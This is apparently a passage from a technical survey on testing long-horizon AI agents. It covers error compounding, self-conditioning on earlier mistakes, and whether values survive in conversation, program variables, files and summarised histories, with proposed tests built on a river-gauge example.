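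The derivation assumes that *p* is the same at every step, that mistakes at different steps are independent, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer the formula as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the first assumption. However, *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that, for some models, mistakes on one kind of carry in long additions fit an independent coin flip at each carry.

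The river task has six broad steps: fetch the readings, convert them, compute the baseline, save the file, set the threshold and flag the high days. Suppose the agent gets each step right 95% of the time when a tester poses it alone with correct inputs. The formula then predicts that the agent will complete 0.95⁶, or about 74%, of whole runs. If it completes only 55%, it may be choosing the wrong steps, losing values between steps, or drifting, which means getting less accurate as the run goes on. If supplying the plan raises the score to about 74%, planning probably caused the gap. If the score stays at 55%, lost values or drift are more likely.

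A tester needs a lot of data before trusting such a gap. If the 95% comes from 120 trials in total, the true rate could plausibly be between 90% and 98%, and the prediction for six steps between 53% and 89%. A score of 55% falls within that range, so it would not be clearly too low.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can also mislead testers. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes on half of the tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half, for an average of 95%. It completes 77% of six-step tasks, close to the 74% the formula predicts. For sixty-step tasks the formula predicts 5%, but the agent completes 50%, because it finishes all of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones. A tester who saw only the overall scores might wrongly conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works, or that it corrects its mistakes.

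This problem has complicated a debate about agents on realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents might have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would take. In 2026 Ord concluded instead that the failure rate declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves of success against task length cannot establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant failure rates can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of each task are more informative. For five leading models in an older set of runs, they gave evidence against a declining rate, but only under assumptions that the data could not verify. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires the same task at several lengths, which the running sum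 provides.

### Near-perfect first steps, short horizons

Sinha and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Each model received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

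Qwen3-32B's step accuracy started close to 100% and fell as the run went on, so compounding alone doesn't explain its horizon of 15, although a constant step accuracy of about 95% would produce the same horizon. Larger models lasted for more steps than smaller ones even where both were almost perfect on the first step.

To find the source of the errors, Sinha and colleagues split the task into parts. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a number or only add two numbers. When they received each number directly and had to add it to their running total, accuracy declined slowly, but it declined much faster in the full task, which also requires the lookup. Sinha and colleagues attribute most of the decline to managing the total. However, removing the lookup helped considerably, so the difficulty seems to come from combining the lookup with the running total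 rather than from remembering a number.

In most set-ups, about 10% of answers broke the format rules. Qwen3-8B did worse because it often wrote its working, such as "39 + 51 = 90", where only the total should go. Sinha and colleagues count these answers as errors, but a tester measuring execution alone should count them separately, because the sum may well be right.

### Errors that follow errors

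Step accuracy could fall because the conversation gets longer or because the model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers in the conversation history with answers containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history had the same number of turns, so any difference in accuracy between versions came from the errors.

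Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. A correct update from a wrong total still counts as correct, so inherited wrong totals alone don't explain this further drop. They attribute it to training, which teaches models to produce likely continuations of a text, because another mistake is a likely continuation of a history full of mistakes.

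Much larger models overcame the length effect but not self-conditioning. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history but got worse as errors in the history increased. Asking models to check their earlier answers didn't reliably help, partly because the checking used up the context window and introduced new mistakes. Keeping only the most recent turns helped. That works for a running sum, where only the latest total matters, but on the river task it could delete the baseline.

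Thinking before answering had the largest effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason at length before they answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training favors correct results over likely continuations. They also observed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which would limit the influence of earlier errors. Prompting Gemma3 models to "think step by step" did not stop earlier errors from reducing their accuracy.

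Later work shows that thinking does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a failed solution to a problem, told them to check it, and asked for a new solution. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% without the failed solution to 17.5% with it. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed on those problems (88.8% to 88.1%), but fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on 21 problems from a 2025 competition. Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect in the open models tested.

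These results don't contradict the Qwen3 finding, because a failed solution to the same problem influences a model more than a wrong total from fifty turns ago. But they do limit the finding to histories like those of the running sum. An agent that retries a failed step with its first attempt still in its context is closer to the situation that Cheng and colleagues tested. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that open models repeated wrong multiple-choice answers from their context even when the experimenters had picked those answers at random, so the mistakes need not be typical of the model.

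Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested how errors persist over 400 steps, using Qwen3 models with thinking turned off. In each step the model received a record containing a code and two numbers. It had to report how many records it had seen so far, copy the code and add the numbers, or flag the record if the code had appeared before. Serval scored each part separately. Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 steps, and a repeat on a second machine gave the same result. The count only goes up by one, whereas the running sum requires a lookup and an addition of up to two digits. Serval notes that the model may simply have been continuing a pattern when it counted.

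Serval then changed one of the model's replies so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong value. Its step accuracy would have looked perfect from then on, even though every later count was wrong. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right value within two steps. The model could use the correct value when given it, but did not recover it by itself.

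Irrelevant text also made the count fail, separately from any effect of past mistakes. When Serval put a block of it before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, while the additions were affected much less, if at all. A harness that inserts retrieved documents or repeated instructions into the prompt might therefore make an agent lose track of its progress without making it noticeably worse at individual steps.

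### From running sums to real workflows

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. In September 2025, GPT-5 processed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, all with thinking. Without any written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 processed no more than six. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the counts are of historical interest. They also measure something different from the 15-turn result, because a model that receives all the words at once doesn't have to carry a total from one turn to the next.

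One objection to the test is that a sensible agent would not do this work itself. On the river task, it would run a short program to compute the average. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, which offer many possible actions, often have several valid plans, and may let the agent undo its mistakes. Even "necessary" seems too strong for an agent that can hand the arithmetic to a program, though it would still have to pass the right values from one tool to the next.

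Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested this with working tools. Their agent computed an MD5 hash, a 32-character fingerprint of a text, which takes 64 rounds and 196 tool calls. The tools did all the arithmetic. The agent had to make the calls in order, carry four large numbers between them and rearrange those numbers after each round. Every correct value is known in advance, so Pai and Xian could find the exact call where a run went wrong.

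With one hosting provider, gpt-oss-120b produced the correct hash in 21 of the 34 runs that produced any hash, or 62%. The formula predicts only 14% if each call has a 99% chance of being right, and a 62% success rate corresponds to about 99.75% per call. Another 71 runs ended without a hash. Counting them as failures lowers the success rate to 20% and the implied accuracy to about 99.2% per call. Some of the 71 were development runs that Pai and Xian had aborted, so the fair figure lies between these two estimates.

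The failures were correlated. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and no successful run did. The most common error was rearranging the four numbers wrongly. In a version where a second model did the arithmetic, correcting all of that model's results did not make a run succeed if the agent had already mixed up the numbers. Arithmetic and state persistence were therefore separate causes of failure, and state persistence was the more common one.

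Success also depended on whether the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning in the history. When the harness removed it, runs usually failed within 12 to 24 calls. The Qwen3 thinking models had done well on the running sum without their earlier reasoning, though. The difference may be that each answer in the running sum contains everything the model needs for the next turn, while the hashing agent must also keep track of which round it is in and which number goes where.

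An agent may not follow a plan it is given, as the skipped rounds show. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) measured this on written business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, in 15,475 trials with four open models. In one condition, the model received the whole procedure at the start. In the other, a server sent one step at a time and waited for the model to report a result before sending the next.

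With the whole procedure in the prompt, the models called at least half of the expected tools in 76% to 95% of runs. On a task that involved checking the identity of business customers, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that called none of the required checking tools. Releasing one step at a time raised the share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools to 95% to 99%, but two of the larger models used every expected tool in slightly fewer runs with this method.

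The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The smallest, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points when Schabert and Peters counted only correct answers from runs that followed the procedure. The three larger models lost between 2.5 and 4.7 points of ordinary accuracy, possibly because they could no longer look ahead or work around a flaw in the instructions. The running sum also gives the model its plan one turn at a time, so it measures execution under close guidance. A model that does well on it may still skip steps when it has the whole plan and must track its own place.

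To check whether self-conditioning matters outside their task, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimate that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resemble self-conditioning. These estimates are weak evidence because nobody edited the histories of these runs to see whether removing the early mistakes would have prevented the later ones. In one of their examples, an agent endlessly rewords a search and pages through irrelevant results, which could equally come from a bad plan.

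*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a Claude model to trace the first fault in each of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The model placed 34 of these faults at the point where an agent issued or ran an operation and 24 where an agent chose or revised a plan or action. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The formula's assumption that agents never correct their mistakes fits these runs well, but the sample contains only failures, and runs in which an agent fixed its mistake would mostly have succeeded.

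## Testing whether derived values and saved files carry over

In the running sum and the hashing task, the agent kept its results as text in the conversation. Most agents can also keep results in the variables of a running program, or in files and databases. Each location can fail in its own way, so a test of state persistence has to control where the value is stored when the agent needs it.

### Three places where state can live

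Agents keep values in the conversation text by default, but they can lose a value there even if nothing deletes it. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on checking the summaries that replace long histories, cites measurements in which models' accuracy fell by 13.9% to 85% as the text got longer, although all the relevant information was still present.

An agent that writes Python can instead store the river's baseline in a variable and refer to it by name, without copying the number. *DSAEval* (2026), a data analysis benchmark, keeps one Python process running throughout a session for this purpose. The variables disappear if the process restarts. Files and databases survive a restart, but the agent has to write the right content and later find and read it.

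| Location | The baseline on the river task | What a test must control |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | The figure 2.14 in an earlier tool result | The distance to the step that needs it, the similar figures in between, and whether the harness shortens the history |
| Program variable | A variable holding 2.14 | Whether the program keeps running, and whether the figure also appears in the conversation |
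| File or database | A line in a saved file | The file's content, any other route to the value, and what the tester clears between runs |

### What a correct answer can hide

A correct final answer shows persistence only if the later step needs a value that the agent cannot guess, look up again or easily recompute. The baseline in the original river task does not meet this condition, because the cleaned file holds the whole year's readings and an agent that has lost the value 2.14 can average them again.

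*You don't need long context* (2026) gives an example that meets the condition, in which a tool repeatedly tosses a coin and reports the outcome. Nobody can recompute a random outcome, so the record is the only source, and a summary of fixed length must eventually lose some of the tosses.

Even when a task uses a derived value, an agent with its full history in view may only be reading the value from that history. The hashing task tested this ability to find one figure among hundreds. The ability is real, but it doesn't show that the agent would still have the figure after the harness shortened the history or the session ended.

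### Four tests on the river task

The first test uses a value created at run time. The agent works out one year's baseline, then uses it to flag high days in the following year.

1. In every run, the API adds a different random amount to the first year's readings. The correct baseline is 2.14 metres in one run and 2.37 in another, so the agent cannot know it in advance.
2. The agent fetches the twelve months and computes the baseline with a tool. The tester records the result. If it is already wrong, the run doesn't count towards the persistence score.
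3. The tester closes off the first year's readings, both in the API and in the cleaned file, so the agent cannot compute the baseline again.
4. The agent does a fixed number of other steps. Some return similar figures, such as an average of 2.41 metres for a neighbouring river.
5. The agent flags the days in the second year when the river was more than one metre above the first year's baseline. The tester checks the threshold as well as the dates.

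The second year should include a day at 3.30 metres, which the agent will flag if it uses a baseline of 2.14 and miss if it uses 2.41. Without such a day, an agent using the wrong baseline could still flag the right dates.

The second test checks the content of the saved file. A file with the right name may contain only column headings, readings still in feet, or eleven months of data. The tester compares every row with a correct copy and checks that each date appears exactly once. To separate writing errors from reading errors, the tester runs the flagging step twice, once with the agent's own file and once with the correct copy. If the agent succeeds only with the correct copy, it wrote the file incorrectly. If it fails with both, it made a mistake in reading the file or in flagging.

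In the third test, the tester leaves the data available and reads the log of calls to see whether the agent reused the baseline or computed it again. *Cache the Knowledge, Not Just the Prompt* (2026) did this for chains of related questions about a set of data. Claude Haiku 5.5 had 144 cases in which a question could build on earlier work. In sessions that kept every earlier definition in Datalog, a logic-based query language, the agent reused earlier work in all 144. It wrote the earlier code out again in 140 cases in the Python sessions and 114 in the SQL sessions. Claude Opus 5.5 reused earlier work in 35 of 36 cases in the SQL sessions, so reuse depends on the model as well as the language. An agent that repeats its earlier code can still get every answer right, so the tester can tell only from the log that it didn't reuse its earlier result.

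Recomputing is sometimes better than reusing a stored copy. When the experimenters changed the data between questions, 11 of 16 answers would have been wrong if the agent had relied on a stored copy. A persistence test therefore has to keep the underlying data fixed, or it will penalise agents for recomputing when it was sensible to do so.

In the fourth test, the tester clears one or more of the three locations just before the flagging step, with the original readings still closed off:

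| What the tester clears | Where the baseline can still be | What a correct threshold shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Conversation, program or file | The agent found the value somewhere |
| Conversation | Program or file | The agent had stored the value and could find it |
| Conversation and program | File | The agent had saved the value and read it back |
| All three | Nowhere | The agent could guess the value, or the tester missed a copy |

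After clearing the conversation, the tester has to repeat the task instructions, or the agent won't know what to look for. The result also depends on whether the agent knew in advance that it would lose its history. The test covers storing and retrieving the baseline if the instructions tell the agent to save it, and otherwise also covers whether the agent realises that the number is worth saving.

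*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studies whether a claim from one chat affects a later one. The second session never receives the first transcript, so the claim can reach it only through saved files. *PAST-Bench* (2026) adds a control by running each agent with and without access to the state it kept from earlier sessions. The model, prompt, tools and limits stay the same, so the difference between the paired scores measures the value of that state.

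Clearing everything is difficult. *Scientific Agents* (2026), which tested agents on biology problems, ran them in containers (isolated software environments) that the hosting service sometimes reused. The service emptied the working folder between runs but left two other folders and any installed software in place. In a persistence test, a baseline saved in one of those two folders could carry over to the next run, which the last row of the table would reveal.

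### Variables in a running program

Data analysis suits these tests because analysts often answer later questions using tables they built for earlier ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced DSEval in *Benchmarking Data Science Agents*, where an agent works through a series of problems in one Python session. They call it a session dependency when a problem uses a variable from an earlier one. In DSEval's two sets of linked problems, the dependent chains average about four problems and the longest has ten.

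DSEval scores these series in two ways. By default, it resets the session to the correct state before each problem, so a wrong variable from problem 2 cannot affect problem 3. In the other setting, the agent's mistakes stay in the session. The difference between the two scores shows how much an agent's earlier errors damage its later work. On problems based on public datasets, the agent Chapyter passed 34.1% with the reset and 26.0% without it, while Code Interpreter API barely changed (42.4% and 41.7%). Both agents ran on GPT-3.5, so the scores themselves are dated.

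Zhang and colleagues also varied what the model could see of the session. The best agent passed 13.9% of the problems when it saw only the question, so guessing rarely worked. It passed 53.8% when it also saw the earlier code, and 52.3% when it saw descriptions of the current variables instead. When mistakes were left in the session, these scores fell to 40.4% with the code and 51.5% with the descriptions. One explanation is that a description shows what a variable actually contains, which may differ from what the earlier code suggests. However, on a set of easier exercises with mistakes left in place, seeing only the code lowered scores very little, so the advantage of variable descriptions may not be general.

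DSEval also fails an answer that changes a variable it should have left alone. On the river task, an agent might convert the stored readings from feet to metres for one calculation and overwrite the originals. That calculation would be right, but a later step that converted the readings again would be wrong.

In benchmarks of nested calls, one call's output is an input to the next, and the software passes the value between them. *NESTFUL* (2024) has more than 1,800 such tasks. Each call gets a label, which later calls use to refer to its result. For example, to multiply the area of a rectangle, the model writes a reference to the area call's result instead of the number. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that the model must choose the right output field and connect it to the right argument, and that the benchmark then runs the calls and checks the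 answer. A pass therefore shows that the model connected the steps correctly, but not that it can keep a value.

Ran, Wan and colleagues tested persistent variables more directly in *CaveAgent* (January 2026, revised June 2026). CaveAgent is a harness in which the model writes Python and the program keeps all variables from one turn to the next. Ran and colleagues built the harness themselves and intended the test to show that the harness works.

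In the first part of the test, the agent handles 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 variables at once, with 15 checks at each level. A program inspects the variables after each turn instead of relying on the agent's reply. DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 100% at every level. Qwen3-Coder, a much smaller model, scored 94.4%, 100%, 80%, 80% and 100% as the number of variables rose. Those scores don't fall steadily, and a drop from 100% to 80% means three errors in 15 checks. The larger models showed no sign of a limit below 25 variables, and the test was too easy to show which of them is better.

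The published example also demands less memory than one might expect from its 20 variables. The agent records facts about a start-up company, and later messages mostly supply the new values, such as 150 employees or revenue of $15 million. One check is whether the founding year is still 2020, but the program keeps that value unless the agent overwrites it. The agent does have to add to existing lists without deleting their contents. The example mainly tests whether the agent updates the right variables and leaves the others alone.

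The second part has two scenarios of 40 turns, each split across two conversations. In a simulated smart home, the user gives relative instructions such as "turn up the music more", which the agent can follow only if it knows the current volume. In a simulated bank account, each balance depends on the one before, so an early mistake would make most later balances wrong. For example, one customer owes 2,000 at 8% interest, so the debt becomes 2,160. Two turns later, the agent must pay 15% of the customer's balance or 15% of the loan, whichever is smaller. The payment comes to 195, which leaves a debt of 1,965.

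| Model | Smart home | Bank account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.5% | 100% |
| Kimi K2 | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 77.5% | 85% |

These scores show that good models can work reliably with variables that a program keeps for them. They don't show how much the persistent program helped, because the agent also had the conversation and could read the volume or the balance from its variable at any time. Ran and colleagues didn't compare a program that keeps its variables with one that restarts after each turn, which would have isolated the effect of persistence.

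The CaveAgent paper compares three ways of working that roughly match the three locations of state. On tasks about connected devices, finance and online shopping, the agent used CaveAgent's variables, ordinary tool calls whose results stayed in the conversation, or a command line with instructions to save results in files.

| Model | Variables | Conversation | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 94.6% | 98% |
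| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 88% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 83% | 48% | 62% |

Each figure comes from a single run of the task set. The conditions also differed in more than where results were stored, because writing code lets an agent combine several calls in one step. The agents did not always store results where the experimenters intended. In the file condition, Qwen3-Coder wrote files in 41% of its commands, but Gemini did so in only 8% and often combined several tool calls in one short program. Gemini's 96% is therefore poor evidence about its ability to use saved files.

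### Files, databases and device settings

Whether a tool works can also depend on state outside the conversation. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) simulates a phone on which sending a message requires mobile service. If the service is off, the message fails with an error, and the agent has to turn the service on and try again. The service can't be turned on in low-battery mode, so the agent may have to turn that mode off first. Lu and colleagues call this a state dependency. The user doesn't mention the settings, and the agent discovers the problem by trial and error.

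ToolSandbox saves a copy of the databases and the dialogue at every turn. Each task has milestones, such as a service being on and the right message being in the database, and some milestones must come before others. A program finds the best match between the milestones and the turns of the run that respects this order. Some tasks also have forbidden events, and the score is zero if any of them occurs. Agents can take different routes to the goal under this method, and the saved copies show at which turn a setting changed.

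In 2024, some stronger models did worse than weaker ones on state dependencies. GPT-4 scored 69.2 and Claude 3 Opus 74.5, against 82.6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 84.5 for Claude 3 Sonnet. Lu and colleagues found that the larger models often issued dependent calls at the same time, for example by sending the message before the service was on, which is a planning error. Reacting to the failed message is a form of recovery, so the state-dependency score reflects planning and recovery as well as persistence.

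In the multi-turn part of version 3 of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL v3), the agent receives several user requests in a row. Its calls act on simulated services, such as a file system, and after each turn a program compares the services' state with the state a reference solution produces. If the agent puts a file in the wrong folder, the comparison finds the error at that turn. However, an agent that has forgotten where it put a file can list the folders again, so a correct state doesn't prove that it remembered. Ghugarkar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, note that BFCL v3 also includes long histories and missing functions. CaveAgent's scores of about 94% on BFCL v3 come from single-turn questions, so they are not evidence about persistence.

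An end-state comparison can show what an agent changed as well as whether the final database is correct. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) copies every table before and after a run and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or changed. Its 224 tasks use replicas of four workplace services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. In one task, the agent has to delete a misfiled copy of a document and tag the correctly filed one. The task's designers specify one deletion and one update, and a program checks that both occurred.

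Every change must match the specification or affect only a field that the designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last edit. Any other change sets the score for the whole task to zero. An agent that meets eight of ten requirements but deletes an unrelated file gets 0 out of 10. On the river task, an agent that saved the August readings twice would also get zero under this rule, even if its list of high days was right.

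Without documentation, Agent-Diff scores ranged from 38.0 for Llama 4 Scout to 88.1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. These scores also reflect how well each model worked out an unfamiliar service. In 66% of the tasks, the agent had to search for the identifiers it needed, and it could usually search again if it lost one. Agent-Diff therefore measures whether the right changes persist in the service. A tester would also need the log of the agent's calls to learn whether it carried an identifier from one step to another.

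Ghugarkar and colleagues' MAVEN-Bench records reuse more explicitly. In its 100 mathematics and physics problems, the agent can store each tool's result under an identifier. In one example, the agent calculates the derivative of a formula in the first step, stores it, and retrieves it in a later request. Researchers can therefore tell from the log whether the agent retrieved a result or calculated it again.

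Ghugarkar and colleagues ask how often agents should reuse stored results and how often they should recalculate them, but they report no separate score for reuse. GPT-4.1 scores each run out of 100, with 70 points for tool use, 20 for correctness and 10 for the general approach. GPT-OSS-120b averaged 88.9 points but solved only 48% of the problems correctly. An agent could score highly while recalculating every result, so the total does not measure persistence. A tester could measure it from the stored results by counting how often an agent retrieved a result that it needed again.

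### What survives a summary

Long tasks add a problem that a clean restart does not, because part of the history survives in altered form. Codex compacts the history once it passes a certain length. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that other harnesses summarise at fixed intervals, so a summary can interrupt a subtask and drop information that the agent still needs.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) isolates how well a model summarises an agent's history. Its 200 tasks cover web research, programming and office work, and an agent solved each of them in all three runs with its history intact. The model under test summarises the history partway through a task, and a second model, the same in every test, continues from the summary with the files and the rest of the environment unchanged. Success fell to 56.7% on average across twelve models, and the best model reached 68.5%.

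Chance may account for some of that drop, as in the cheapest-plan test. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100% before the selection, the tasks that passed three runs would pass a fourth 80% of the time. The real spread is unknown, but the average of 56.7% is well below 80%, so the summaries probably removed information that the second model needed.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on three benchmarks of long research and programming tasks. It compares five methods of shortening the history, using Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two results are compatible if the long tasks leave most of their state in files. An agent that has lost its notes on a program can reopen the program, but it can't look up a figure that appeared only in the conversation.

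The logs in *CliffCompaction* (2026) show agents re-reading files they have already opened. When Kimi K2.7 fixed software problems with its full history, it took 36.7 steps per task, 10.9 of which were re-reads. When its history was limited to about 16,000 tokens, three methods that deleted old tool results added between 3.8 and 5.0 re-reads per task, while an ordinary summary added only 1.3 steps in total. *CliffCompaction* suggests that an agent is less likely to return to the source when it has a plausible paraphrase than when it sees an obvious gap. Re-reading less is a disadvantage if the paraphrase is wrong.

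A success rate doesn't measure this extra work. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) therefore counts the extra interactions an agent needs to recover lost information. In its tests, a summary preserved nearly everything the agent needed. These counts diverged when the harness kept only the most recent part of the conversation and dropped information that later steps needed. On the river task, such a harness would delete the baseline because it was old.

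To find out whether one particular item survives, a tester can plant it before the summary and ask about it afterwards. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) does this with side constraints, which are extra instructions from the user, and two-choice questions. One condition summarises a history that contains the constraint. Another adds the constraint after the summary, which gives the best score the model could achieve with that summary. A third leaves the constraint out of the full history, to show how often the model gives the right answer anyway. The share of the possible benefit that survives is

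$$\frac{c_{\text{summary}} - c_{\text{absent}}}{c_{\text{best}} - c_{\text{absent}}},$$

where each *c* is the share of correct answers in that condition. If a model answers correctly 60% of the time without the constraint, 90% with the constraint added afterwards and 75% after the summary, half of the benefit has survived. The raw score of 75% would have looked better than that.

The same method works for the baseline, with 2.14 and 2.41 as the two choices. But a direct question also reminds the agent that the value matters. An agent may answer it correctly and still use the wrong figure when it flags the days, so the tester should also run the flagging step without the question.

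### Persistence supplied by the harness

*You don't need long context* distinguishes information that must be in the model's context from information the agent can retrieve when needed. With a harness that keeps a full, searchable record, a model that retains earlier information poorly can therefore still perform well. DSEval gave an early example of how much the harness matters. It tested two agents that used GPT-3.5, CoML and Jupyter-AI, and both passed 78.6% of the exercises when each problem started from a correct session. When earlier mistakes were left in place, CoML still passed 78.6%, but Jupyter-AI passed only 55.1%. CoML gave the model the session's current variables and Jupyter-AI didn't, but CoML also had an automatic error fixer, so the variables may not explain the whole difference.

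*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness designed to preserve state across requests. At each step, the model receives the current request, the latest tool result, the entries it is working with and an index that briefly summarizes each entry from earlier requests. It can add or revise entries for the current request, open an earlier entry, or act. When the request is complete, the harness saves the new entries with the tool results that support them.

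One of their examples shows why the supporting results matter. A user books hotel A for $200 and plans to switch if hotel B gets cheaper. Much later, B drops to $160. Cancelling A costs $80, so switching would bring the total to $240. An agent that remembers only the two prices would wrongly switch, but FlowState's entry for the booking links to the cancellation terms.

Li and colleagues compared FlowState with a harness that kept the full history in view, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both. On τ³-Bench, FlowState raised the pass rate from 58.0% to 78.0% on the airline tasks and from 73.7% to 81.6% on the shop tasks. A table that named only the model could therefore correctly list either 58% or 78% for the airline tasks. Keeping the full history also didn't guarantee that the model would use it well.

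Better persistence may not account for the whole gain. On the airline tasks, the pass rate rose by 20 points, but the accuracy of the final database rose by only 7.5. FlowState also prompts the model to write down its goals, plans and judgements, which could improve its planning or its replies to the customer.

MemoryArena, a benchmark in which later requests depend on earlier ones, shows a similar but smaller effect. With FlowState, DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed 37.5% of the mathematics tasks, up from 30%, and 5.3% of the shopping tasks, up from none. GPT-5.6-terra also improved on both but stayed at 50% on physics. A harness can therefore change the gap between two models as well as their individual scores.

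Li and colleagues then removed parts of FlowState. When fixed rules created the stored entries instead of the model, no shopping or travel task succeeded. When all earlier entries stayed in view instead of opening on request, 3.3% of the shopping tasks succeeded, compared with 5.3% for the complete system. Average progress on those tasks was slightly higher, at 44.7% against 42.9%, but the agent used more than twice as many tokens. So few tasks succeeded that the effect of opening entries on request is uncertain, apart from the reduction in tokens. The evidence is stronger that the model has to help decide what to store. Even a harness built for persistence therefore depends on the model's judgement.

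## Testing whether the agent uses current or outdated state

The persistence tests on the river task keep the first year's data fixed, so the baseline of 2.14 metres is still correct when the agent uses it. In real work, a value can change after the agent has noted it. Suppose that after computing the baseline, the agent receives a notice that the gauge read 0.21 metres too low throughout the first year. The correct baseline is now 2.35 metres and the threshold 3.35, so a day at 3.30 metres in the second year no longer counts as high. An agent that remembers 2.14 correctly for fifty steps and keeps using it will still flag that day.

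*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) defines a tool result as stale if it is still in the agent's context but reading the same source again would return a different result. A test that only checks whether the agent repeats the value it read earlier counts using a stale value as a success.

### Questions about a changing world

In the simplest tests, the model reads a description of a small world and a list of changes, then answers a question about the resulting state. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) uses three such scenarios, in which people swap places in a line, people swap objects, or switches control the lights in three rooms. The questions come after zero to ten updates.

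Most models answered almost perfectly when there were no updates, so they could handle the question format. In the task where objects changed hands, Llama 3 70B was always right after one swap but only 24% of the time after ten. Telling it to reason step by step raised the latter figure to 62%. GPT-4o scored at least 90% on all three tasks, at every number of updates tested. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the test design is now more useful than the scores.

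Rezaee and colleagues compared the models with a "stateless" baseline that ignores every update and answers from the initial description. On the line task, the baseline was still right 39% to 61% of the time after updates, because the original answer often remained correct. They therefore added a version with only questions whose original answer had become wrong. But the line task has two possible answers, left and right, so a model could score 100% on this version by always giving the opposite of the original answer. To prevent this, a test needs some values that change and some that don't.

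### Locks that change without showing their new value

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents that have to act on a changing state. The simulated file system holds three log files and a report, each locked or unlocked. The agent must move every unlocked log file to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked. It has eight turns, with one command per turn.

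At the start, the agent receives a list of which files are locked. Three times in each episode, following commands two, four and six, a background job picks a file at random and toggles its lock. The agent then gets a message naming the file, but not whether it is now locked or unlocked. If beta.log starts out locked and the job toggles it twice, it ends up locked. The agent can spend a turn checking a file or work out the answer from the history, which always stays in the prompt in full. A simple program that replays the history correctly determines whether each file is locked, so a failure cannot be due to missing information.

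The main measure is the violation rate. An attempt is a command to move or delete a file that is still in the logs folder, and it is a violation if the file is locked:

$$V = \frac{\text{attempts on locked files}}{\text{all attempts}}.$$

Reasoning could help in two ways. The agent might work out the current locks just before it acts, or it might reread conclusions from earlier turns. To separate the two, Mouseli and Moayedi switched reasoning on or off and varied how much of the agent's earlier text stayed in the prompt. They then calculated two differences:

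$$\Delta_{\text{gen}} = V_{\text{no reasoning}} - V_{\text{reasoning, not kept}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{ret}} = V_{\text{reasoning, not kept}} - V_{\text{reasoning, kept}}.$$

The first measures the effect of reasoning now, with no earlier reasoning in the prompt. The second measures the effect of keeping earlier reasoning when the agent also reasons now. The violation rates were:

| Model and length | No reasoning | Reasoning, only commands kept | Reasoning, replies also kept | Reasoning, everything kept |
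|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | 28.5% | 4.6% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

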